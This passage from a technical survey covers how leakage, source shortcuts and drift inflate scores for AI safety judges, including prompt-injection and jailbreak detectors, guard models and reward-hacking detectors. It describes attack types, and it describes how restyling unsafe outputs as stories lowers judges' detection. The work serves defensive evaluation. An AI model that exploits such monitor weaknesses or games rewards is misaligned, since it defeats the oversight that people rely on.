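*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of grouping the same safety data. Its classifiers judge requests that come with an image. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and unsafe if the food is spoiled. One of the datasets, MSSBench, has 1,200 records but only 578 images. Every image appears with more than one request and always has the same label, so a classifier that has memorized an image can label its other requests correctly from the image alone.

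The team first grouped the records by the text of the request, but 58.5% of the records still shared an image with a record on the other side of the split. A lookup table based only on image file size could recover every held-out label. The team then ran a second split that kept each image on one side. It tested two kinds of classifier on two models, each time setting the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on separate calibration data. The table shows recall.

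| Model and classifier | Grouped by request text | Grouped by image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reading its ordinary internal states | 88.0% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after a second pass with a safety rubric | 76.1% | 55.8% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, reading its ordinary internal states | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, after a second pass with a safety rubric | 35.0% | 26.0% |

The leak reversed the ranking of the two classifiers for the Qwen model. When the data was grouped by request text, the single-pass classifier looked better than the one that needs a second pass, but on unseen images it caught little more than half as many unsafe requests. The choice of measure also matters, since the single-pass classifier's AUC fell only from 0.982 to 0.899.

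Remembered test images cannot explain the whole drop from 88.0% to 29.9%. If 58.5% of the unsafe test records had an image seen in training and the classifier caught all of them, its recall on the rest must still have been 71% to reach 88.0% overall. The calibration data may account for some of the difference. It also contained images seen in training, so the classifier could give harmless ones very low scores, which would lower the threshold and raise recall on all unsafe records. The two splits also test different records. On a second dataset, where only 2.0% of records shared an image across the split, the same Qwen classifier still fell from 51.6% to 41.3%, while the SmolVLM2 classifier's result barely changed.

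Leakage lowers the score when near-copies have opposite labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of paired texts that are nearly identical but have different labels. After a random split, a classifier reading one layer of a model was only 24.4% accurate, because it gave each test text the label of its near-copy in the training set. When both texts in each pair were kept on the same side of the split, its accuracy was 56%. The paper warns against using held-out accuracy from the leaky split to choose a layer. The same warning applies to any other choice based on a leaky validation set.

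Logs of model outputs fall between these extremes. One model may refuse a dangerous request that another answers in full, so a classifier can't determine the label just by memorizing the request. The risk of leakage is greatest when responses to the same prompt share a label. Some datasets guarantee this by copying the prompt's label to every response, as Jeon and colleagues did for their held-out data. They kept those prompts out of training, but a random split of such a dataset would leak labels by putting responses to the same prompt in both the training and test sets.

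Overlap can also be harmless. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors of rule violations on a test set in which 68% of cases shared a source rule with the training data. Excluding those cases changed the AUC by only 0.006. The most worrying result was in one area of law where 84.5% of cases overlapped, and excluding them lowered the AUC from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 of the 200 cases in that area remained, too few to tell whether the drop came from leakage or chance.

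### PrimeVul and the fall from 68 to 3

A much larger drop in performance occurred in a related task, detecting security flaws in source code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined commonly used datasets and found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in one of them, BigVul, were exact copies of training functions. They then built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C and C++ functions. They trained five models on each dataset and measured F1, shown here as a percentage.

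| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.93 | 5.82 | 19.70 |
| CodeBERT | 62.88 | 4.49 | 20.86 |
| UniXcoder | 65.46 | 1.94 | 21.43 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.26 | 3.09 | 18.05 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30 | 1.91 | 19.61 |

StarCoder2 had the best score on BigVul and the worst when trained and tested on PrimeVul.

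Leakage may not explain all of the fall from 68.26 to 3.09, because Ding and colleagues changed several things at once. They removed copies, replaced the labels, and put the oldest 80% of the functions in training and the newest 10% in the test set. They also kept functions from the same commit (a set of code changes saved together) on the same side of the split. They did not test these changes separately, although their figures allow some rough bounds.

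Exact copies explain little of the fall in F1. Even if StarCoder2 caught every copied function in the BigVul test set, removing those functions would lower its F1 by at most about 6 points, from 68 to 62. This estimate leaves out near-copies and functions from the same commit, which Ding and colleagues also found on both sides of existing splits.

The labels probably matter more. BigVul marks every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, and a manual check cited by Ding and colleagues found only 25% of these labels correct. Ding and colleagues also checked the two labelling rules behind PrimeVul and found them right 86% and 92% of the time. If the 25% holds for BigVul's test set, a detector that flagged only truly vulnerable functions would have a recall of at most 0.25 and an F1 of at most 0.40. StarCoder2 could then reach its F1 of 0.68 only by reproducing many of the wrong labels.

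The second and third columns of the table use the same test set, so the 15 points between 3.09 and 18.05 come from the change in training data. The remaining 50 points between 18.05 and 68.26 combine the effects of copies, labels, time order and the share of vulnerable functions, which is 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. PrimeVul shows that BigVul scores were badly misleading, but a developer can't use it to work out how much a random split inflates a judge's F1.

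### Building a grouped split

A grouped split keeps all related records together in either the training set or the test set. To choose the groups, the developer first has to decide what will be new when the judge is in use. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between training and test records as leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence. A judge that will only score new models on a fixed set of prompts may therefore train on those prompts, though its test should hold out whole models. A judge meant for new prompts needs a test that holds out prompts. The procedure below is for judges of this second kind.

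1. **Normalise a copy of the text.** *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) converts equivalent Unicode characters to one form and collapses repeated spaces, but keeps punctuation and common words, which can be clues to an attack. Skipping this step can leave copies undetected. DiverseVul, one of the datasets that Ding and colleagues checked, had already gone through de-duplication, yet 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions were still copies because they differed in spacing.

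2. **Hash the normalised text.** Identical texts always have the same hash, or fingerprint, so this finds exact copies quickly, even in millions of records. Copies with conflicting labels need a second look, since one of the labels may be wrong.

3. **Link near-copies.** A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of word sequences two texts share by the number that appear in either. Two prompts with 90 distinct sequences each, 80 of them shared, have a similarity of 80 / 100 = 0.8. The developer links every pair above a chosen cut-off.

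4. **Join linked records into groups.** If A is linked to B and B to C, all three go in one group, even if A and C look different. Records that share a prompt, task, run or image in the log's own fields should be linked too.

5. **Assign whole groups to one side.** Jeon and colleagues did this by question, while balancing the share of harmful responses across five parts of the data. Zhang and colleagues used a hash of the group's identifier to choose the side, so later records with the same identifier will land there too.

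6. **Audit the result.** The developer searches for the closest training record to each test record and reads the closest pairs. A deliberately ignorant baseline, like the lookup table of file sizes, can reveal a link that nobody thought to group by.

The third step takes the most computation, because 25,000 prompts form about 312 million pairs. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which tests a filter against malicious instructions hidden in text, uses MinHash for a collection of that size. MinHash applies a hash function to every word sequence in a text and keeps the smallest value. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so the smallest values from several hash functions form a compact signature for each text. The computer then compares only texts whose signatures partly match. With an exact check at a similarity threshold of 0.8, the 25,000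 prompts formed 21,807 groups.

Other teams group examples by whatever repeats in their data. Jiang and colleagues grouped by programming problem, and *RH-Detect* (2026) groups by a hash of the prompt. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tests AI tutors with variants of the same trap question and keeps all variants of a question in the same split. It does this even though its judges are prompted rather than trained, because the team used part of the data to refine their rubric, and a rubric can overfit just as trained weights can.

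### Where grouping fails

Text similarity misses attacks that share a method but few words. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared its test attacks with its training data by four-word sequences. The highest similarity was 0.39, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have linked no test attack to the training data. But the training and test sets share attack templates by design, with different text around them. Comparing meanings instead of words would catch more paraphrases, but it might also link unrelated requests on the same topic. Recording which template produced each prompt when creating the log is more reliable.

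Groups based on templates can still be too narrow. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) one type at a time. Detection was nearly perfect for three types in the wider privilege escalation family, because similar types remained in training. It fell most for appeals to ethics, which had no closely similar type in training. To learn how a judge will handle a method unlike those in training, a developer should therefore hold out the whole family.

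Any similarity cut-off leaves some similar records just below it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that these can still affect a trained model. The experiment concerned tests that use a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. Near-copies can cause these tests to flag records that the model never saw. The researchers removed all families with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained the model, but the tests still made this error at rates of 66% to 71%, with a threshold set for 5%.

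Clustering software may not enforce the similarity cut-off its user sets. *Refnd* (2026) found this problem in a widely used tool for grouping protein fragments, so leakage across the split remained possible. This is another reason to measure similarity again after splitting.

Classifiers may still be able to use shortcuts when an audit finds no overlap between data splits. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) detected no exact or semantic overlap between the training, development and test parts of its web-security benchmark, but simple diagnostic classifiers still picked up regularities in how the team had built the examples. The paper limits its claims to performance on that benchmark.

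Lowering the similarity cut-off catches more near-copies but creates larger groups, since a chain of small similarities can connect texts that have almost nothing in common. If one group contains half the log, putting it in the test set leaves too little data for training, while putting it in the training set leaves the classifier untested on that half.

In the extreme case where a log combines every request with every attack template, linking records that share either one puts the whole log in one group. A developer can still split the log by holding out some requests and some templates, then discarding records that pair a held-out item with a training item. For example, 100 requests and 10 templates produce 1,000 records. Holding out 20 requests and 2 templates leaves 640 records for training and 40 for testing. The other 320 could be kept as two extra test sets of 160 records each, one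 with new requests in old templates and one with old requests in new templates. Comparing the scores would show whether the judge does worse on new requests or new templates.

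## Leakage through the source of the data

Developers often train a judge on data from several sources, such as public attack collections, their own safety tests and samples of ordinary traffic. Each source has its own format, length, topics and style, and a judge can learn to recognise these instead of what makes an output unsafe. A grouped split doesn't prevent this, because two records with unrelated prompts can still come from the same source and share its style.

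The shortcut is easiest to learn when a source contains only one class. If every record in an attack collection is unsafe and every record in a set of office emails is safe, anything that identifies the source also reveals the label. Training rewards the judge as much for recognising an email header as for recognising harm, and the header is much easier to recognise.

In the running example, suppose 140 of the 200 unsafe outputs come from a collection that is entirely unsafe. The other 60 come from ordinary traffic, as do all the safe outputs. A judge that recognises the collection's format catches all 140. If it also catches 20 of the other 60, its overall recall is still 0.80, but its recall on ordinary traffic is 0.33. If next month's 200 unsafe outputs all came from ordinary traffic, it would catch about 67 of them. With 100 false alarms as before, precision would fall from 0.615 to 0.40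 and F1 from 0.696 to 0.37.

### Leaving out one source at a time

A leave-one-source-out test trains the judge on every source except one, tests it on the missing source, and repeats this for each source. *When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security vendor Zenity, applies the test to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its classifiers judge prompts sent to a model rather than the model's outputs, so the size of the effect may differ for judges of outputs.

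The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email or the result of a tool call. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, leaving 17 datasets for the test. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both.

For the main classifier, Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the final layer's hidden state at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability. He tested it with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the pooled prompts at random into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide,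 but only 0.912 when he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. The classifier therefore ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when the dataset was new. With three other language models in place of Llama, the AUC was at least 0.998 under cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 in the leave-one-out test.

The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. These mismatched scales could explain some of the fall. The F1-maximising threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. But the classifiers also ranked prompts poorly within some datasets, with AUCs from 0.655 to 0.994 on the six mixed ones.

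Accuracy on the datasets with official test sets shows how uneven the effect was.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy with dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
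| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The deepset gap is especially uncertain because that dataset's official test set has only 116 prompts.

Enron consists of ordinary office emails, so accuracy on it is one minus the false positive rate. Leaving it out of training raised that rate from 0.8% to 17.4%, probably in part because many of the remaining training emails contained attacks. LLMail consists entirely of malicious emails, and BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, is 95% malicious. A classifier trained on these could learn to associate emails with attacks. Leaving out a source can therefore create a new shortcut as well as expose an old one, and the resulting score may underestimate a judge that will be trained on all the sources.

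The test can also be too optimistic. Fomin found harmless prompts copied across datasets, and these copies made up 10.5% of the prompts. When he left out one harmless dataset, copies of some of its prompts could remain in another, which may have made the false positive rate lower than it would be on new text.

### Shortcuts or unfamiliar attacks

Datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time when it was given the final layer's hidden states directly. The safety classifier could therefore have used the source as a cue, but these results don't show that it did.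 Password-extraction attempts and office emails would be easy to separate even without artefacts.

Single-class sources cannot explain the whole gap. Half of the jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset does not help a classifier predict the label, yet this dataset had the largest gap in the table. The average gap was 12.5 points across the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA. In a mixed dataset, a classifier can still learn how the dataset's creators tended to write attacks, which may not help it on other datasets.

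Fomin looked for such shortcuts by checking which features lost weight when he left out a dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight when some dataset was missing. With the other cut-offs he tried, the count ranged from 7 to 28. Some of the 14 may be legitimate, since a feature that detects a real attack would also lose weight if he left out the only dataset containing that attack. When he removed all 14 features, the AUC fell by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

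He also tried seven standard remedies, none of which closed it:

- Giving less weight to large datasets, by two different formulas, lowered the aggregate leave-one-out result by 1.0 and 0.5 points.
- Balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8 points, and balancing the classes made almost no difference.
- Adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information about the dataset, raised it by 0.4 points but gave unstable results.
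- Deleting the suspected shortcut features from a classifier built on Gemma-3-27B raised it by 0.7 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points.

The last of these is the most informative. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identified the dataset must also have carried information about attacks. The effect of removing them varied widely, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions planted in tool results. One would expect this if each dataset has its own style and its own kinds of attack.

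It also supports an objection to the leave-one-out test. The left-out dataset may contain attacks unlike any in the remaining training data, in which case a low score would reflect a lack of relevant examples, not leakage. Fomin ran another test that helps to assess this, leaving out every dataset in the same category instead of just one.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
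|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The other dataset in the category had clearly helped the classifier catch plain harmful requests, but related datasets had hardly helped with jailbreaks and indirect injections. Either the classifier had learned details specific to each dataset, or the datasets shared a category name but contained quite different attacks. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the classifier caught 91% of the requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, which is in the same category but also includes requests that depend on accompanying context.

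The gap between 0.996 and 0.912 therefore combines the effects of source shortcuts and unfamiliar attacks. The combined effect is what matters to someone who wants to use the judge on a new source. To separate the two, a developer would need several sources that each contain safe records and several attack methods. The developer could then test the judge on familiar methods from a new source and on new methods from a familiar source, and compare the drops in score.

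### Held-out sources in RH-Detect

*RH-Detect* is closer to the judges discussed here because it classifies model behavior rather than user requests. It combines eleven public datasets on reward hacking, totaling 92,761 rows. Its main experiments use six of them, containing 5,021 responses and agent runs of up to 32,000 tokens. It splits the data by prompt hash, which keeps a hack and an honest answer to the same prompt in the same split, but paraphrases of a prompt could still end up in different splits.

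The researchers first tested six language models as prompted judges, without training them on any of this data. Two of the six sources, METR's MALT and a set called TRACE, contain agent runs with many steps and tool calls. The four strongest judges with results on all six sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four. For example, Qwen 3.5 Flash was 96.1% accurate on the other four and 80.2% on these two, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was 95.9% and 82.5% accurate, respectively. The weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, was more accurate on these two sources (83.0%) than on the other four (73.6%).

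The researchers hadn't trained the judges, so a leaky training split can't explain these drops. The agent runs may be harder to judge, although they also differ from the other data in length, type of task and method of labelling. A low score on a held-out source is therefore weak evidence of leakage unless an untrained judge does better on the same source.

The overall AUC hides much of this variation because it compares every unsafe record with every safe one, including records from different sources. Suppose source A has 90 unsafe and 10 safe records, and source B has 10 unsafe and 90 safe. A judge scores every record from A above every record from B, but ranks the records within each source at random. It ranks all 8,100 pairs of an unsafe A and a safe B correctly, gets about half of the 1,800 within-source pairs right, and gets the remaining 100 pairs, of an unsafe B and a safe A, wrong.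 Its overall AUC is 0.90, although its AUC within each source is only 0.5, no better than chance.

Each of the six sources in RH-Detect contains roughly equal numbers of hacks and honest records, which limits this kind of inflation. The larger problem is that the two sets of agent runs make up only 19% of the records, so they have little effect on the pooled AUC. Qwen 3.5 Flash has the highest pooled AUC, 0.962 against 0.960 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but when every source is weighted equally, Gemini leads by 0.951 to 0.943.

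The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer yes or no, leaving out one source at a time. They did each training run three times, with different random seeds. The table gives the AUC on the left-out source before training and the average after training on the other five.

| Source left out | Records | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
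| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average over sources | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

The first column of scores, from before training, helps to distinguish a source that is hard from one the judge fails to generalise to. TRACE was already the hardest source, and training on the other five barely helped. School of Reward Hacks was much easier, but training on the other sources made the judge worse at it. Difficulty alone can't explain that drop, so the judge must have learned something from the other sources that was misleading on this one.

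Differences between the datasets may explain this result. Without School of Reward Hacks, more than half of the remaining records come from Jozdien, where the hacks and the honest answers respond to different prompts, so a judge could learn to predict the label from the prompt. In School of Reward Hacks, most prompts appear once with a hack and once with an honest answer, so the prompt would not help predict the label. The experiment did not test this explanation.

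When all six sources were in the training data and only the prompts were new, the same model reached an AUC of 0.997. A developer who grouped the data by prompt but ignored the source would see this result. The difference from 0.895 is only a rough measure of the source effect, because the 0.997 is pooled over 514 records and the judge had more training data. Still, the difference is similar to the gap Fomin found for prompts.

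Changing the format had a larger effect. RH-Detect also includes multiple-choice questions, in which one answer represents the bad behaviour. A judge trained on these scored 0.999 on new multiple-choice questions but 0.492 on the open-ended records, where the untrained model had scored 0.783. Training on open-ended records likewise lowered the multiple-choice score, from 0.587 to 0.445.

AUC can also stay high when a fixed threshold works poorly. On Matonski, training on the other sources slightly raised the AUC, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 93% to 83%. The judge still ranked the records well, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

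### Public test sets and judges trained by others

A leave-one-source-out test requires retraining, so only someone who has the training data can run it. Most people who compare guard models download finished ones and may not know what data the developers used. The developers might have trained the model on a public benchmark or used the benchmark to choose between versions. In either case, a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence of how the model performs on new material.

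One way to address this leakage is to write new test prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 of his own. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that guard models may have trained on the public benchmarks, but says the data aren't enough to prove it.

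About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A judge that never flagged anything would therefore score about 31 points lower on the new set, even though it had learned nothing from either. Recall on the harmful prompts is a fairer comparison. Young's published figures allow an estimate of it, although his table of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445. The other counts are consistent if he did not use 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the public collections.

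The last two columns below are calculated on that assumption. They give ranges because the published accuracies don't show how each judge did on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
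| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse on the new attacks, since its recall fell by at least 53 points. But Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy with little or no change in recall, so nearly all of its apparent failure to generalise came from the smaller share of harmless prompts. Accounting for that smaller share also weakens Young's claim that every model did substantially worse on new attacks.

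The new prompts also posed a harder and partly different task. Young wrote many of them as research or business requests that avoid openly harmful language. In one, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. A guard model trained to flag requests for weapons or malware could reasonably let this request through, because it is suspicious mainly in context. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (kappa = 0.89), but this doesn't show that each guard model's developers would have used the same definition of harmful.

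The results on the public prompts are also evidence against contamination as a full explanation. Across all the models, the error rate was 57% on jailbreaks gathered from the internet in 2022 and 2023, and 55% on another public jailbreak dataset. It was between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, where most requests are stated plainly. Any training on the two jailbreak datasets did not make their prompts easy for the models. A better test of contamination would compare the public prompts with new ones written to the same specification and labelled by the same rules.

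### A fall from F1 1.000 to 0.000

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger drop. The F1 of the detector protectai-v2 fell from 1.000 on their own test of 50 prompts to 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which they interpret as evidence of memorisation. Most of the team works at Quickium Technology, and the paper presents their own detector as an alternative.

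The first test is too small and too easy to support a strong conclusion. A language model wrote its 50 prompts and, as the team acknowledges, may have reproduced well-known attack patterns. A model that had learned those patterns could score perfectly without having memorised any of the test prompts.

The second test measured something else, because half of its prompts are plain harmful requests with no prompt injection or jailbreak. One example is a request for a script that secretly uses someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector, which he describes as a dedicated prompt-injection detector, and found that it caught 100% of password-extraction attempts and 74% of jailbreaks, but 0% of plain harmful requests. That result is a good reason not to use it as a general safety filter, but it is poor evidence of memorisation because the detector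 wasn't built to catch such requests. Its 8% recall on indirect prompt injections is a more serious failure, since catching them is part of its intended task.

The F1 of 0.000 is also questionable. Neves and colleagues present it as the best F1 over a range of thresholds. But the test had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The range evidently did not go that low. The detector's AUC was 0.600, so it ranked prompts poorly, but somewhat better than chance. The team's own detector reached an F1 of 0.714, only slightly above the 0.667 from flagging everything, and it falsely flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

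### Holding out attacks but not safe data

A held-out test can also be too easy. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions by scoring each query individually and looking for groups of similar queries within a session. When the team left out each family of attacks in turn, AdvGuard had a mean recall of 99.98% on the missing families, a mean F1 of 99.99% and no false positives.

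Leaving an attack family out of training makes only the unsafe test examples new. If the safe examples in training and testing come from the same pool, a judge can learn to recognise that pool and flag everything else. In testing, it would catch almost any new attack and raise no false alarms, without having learned what an attack is. AdvGuard's evaluation draws its single-turn safe queries from five datasets, including school maths problems, film reviews and reading-comprehension questions. Few of these would resemble a request to reveal hidden instructions, so even a judge that hadn't seen them before could probably tell most of them from such an attack.

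Nayan and colleagues' main tests also suggest that the test on missing families was easy. In the main tests, which mixed attacks with safe queries, recall ranged from 91.14% to 100% and the false positive rate reached 3.4%. An unfamiliar attack should be no easier to catch than a familiar one, so the better result on missing families probably comes from how the team assembled that test. The families also share the goal of obtaining the hidden instructions, though they generate their queries differently.

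A stricter test would leave out a safe source together with each attack family, preferably a source that resembles the attacks. For AdvGuard, this could be a log of developers asking for help with their own system prompts. The choice of safe source can greatly change the false positive rate. When Fomin left out each of his five safe datasets in turn, the rate was 0.4% on a set of general instructions and 17.4% on the Enron emails.

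## What changes between old logs and new outputs

A judge that copes well with unfamiliar sources can still get worse over time. Developers train it on logged outputs and then use it on later ones, which may differ because of drift. There are three kinds of drift:

- **The outputs change.** The logged models wrote dangerous instructions as numbered steps, and a new model writes them as a story. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
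- **The base rate changes.** A developer improves a model's refusals, and the unsafe share of its outputs falls from 2% to 1%. The remaining unsafe outputs look the same as before. This is label shift.
- **The meaning of unsafe changes.** A company bans medical dosage advice that it used to allow, so the same output gets a different reference label. This is concept drift.

The table applies one change of each kind to the running example.

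| Change | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.615 | 0.696 |
| Outputs: the judge misses 40 more of the 200 unsafe outputs because of their style | 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.571 |
| Base rate: only 100 outputs are unsafe, and the judge's error rates stay the same | 0.80 | 0.442 | 0.569 |
| Meaning: a new policy makes 100 more outputs unsafe, none of which the judge flags | 0.533 | 0.615 | 0.571 |

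F1 falls to about 0.57 in each case, but the remedies differ. If the outputs have a new style, the judge needs new training examples, and if the policy has changed, the old examples need relabelling. If only the base rate has fallen, the judge still separates safe from unsafe outputs as well as before, so retraining may not help.

### Where drift comes from

New models answer in new ways. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes partial refusals, indirect compliance and answers that open with safety language. In the same study, two judges from different model families gave similar refusal rates for harmless requests but substantially different compliance rates for harmful ones.

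New models can also change the base rate within weeks. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models to write code for predicting risks and checked whether the code accounted for how past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. When the prompt contained no hint of the problem, the share of employment analyses that handled it correctly rose from 20% to 78%. These are errors of method rather than unsafe outputs, but the base rate for a judge detecting them would have fallen from 80% to 22%.

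A new test suite can change the base rate even if the models stay the same. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes a safety benchmark whose developers update its prompts. Scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The modernised prompts lowered scores on average, most for models that were already more compliant. A new suite may also contain a different kind of record, such as the long agent runs on which judges in *RH-Detect* had lower accuracy and AUC.

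Attackers change their methods and vocabulary too. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) includes 194 English test prompts that mention slang or events from after July 2024, around when the judges' training data ends. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, with a gain of 0.09 for GPT-OSS and a slight loss for Qwen3.

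Policy revisions change the labels directly. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 user posts from the social platform RedNotes and labelled them on a four-level risk scale under two versions of a policy on hostility between men and women. The policy change altered the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%. This figure is not an estimate for AI outputs in general, because the posts were written by users and the researchers built the collection to study policy changes.

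### The same content in a new style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite each of the 100 outputs described earlier as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels labelled the rewritten outputs and matched the original labels on 99% to 100% of them. The rewrites were therefore about as harmful as the originals, so any change in the judges' verdicts came mainly from the style.

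On the original outputs, accuracy ranged from 0.70 for ShieldGemma to 0.93 for WildGuard. The table shows how the error rates changed.

| Judge | F1, original | Unsafe missed, original | Unsafe missed, list | Unsafe missed, news | Unsafe missed, story | Safe flagged, original | Safe flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
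| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.63 | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.92 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 0.93 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 unsafe outputs in their original form and 18 when they were made to read like stories. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, a small number to draw conclusions from. The paper's text gives this rise in the miss rate as 0.12, but its table shows 0.10. Formatting the outputs as lists made little difference to any judge.

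The three judges that missed more unsafe stories also flagged fewer safe ones. The story style evidently lowered their scores for both classes, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. It would not recover everything for the HarmBench classifier, whose accuracy also fell from 0.83 to 0.75. Eiras and colleagues found that deliberate attempts to mislead a judge could harm its performance far more than a neutral change of style.

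A new model changes more than the style of the answers, so its effect on a judge is harder to isolate. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Llama Guard's F1 ranged from 44.4% to 74.6% across ten models' answers to adversarial HarmBench requests. Some of this range may come from differences in the base rate, because F1 tends to be higher on models that give more unsafe answers, even if the judge's error rates are the same.

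Simple detectors can be even more specific to one model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) took word lists built from one model's outputs and tested them on other models' outputs. The Gemma list scored 0.970 on Gemma but 0.544 on Qwen. The Llama list scored 1.000 on Llama and 0.673 to 0.705 on the other three models.

How a model refuses also affects the judge's false positive rate. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged refusals that named the dangerous topic, such as a refusal to help make a firearm untraceable. It also labeled 45% of empty responses unsafe, apparently because it classified the harmful request instead. If a new model names the topic when it refuses, or often returns nothing, the false positive rate could rise even though the model is no less safe.

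### Judges that read internal states

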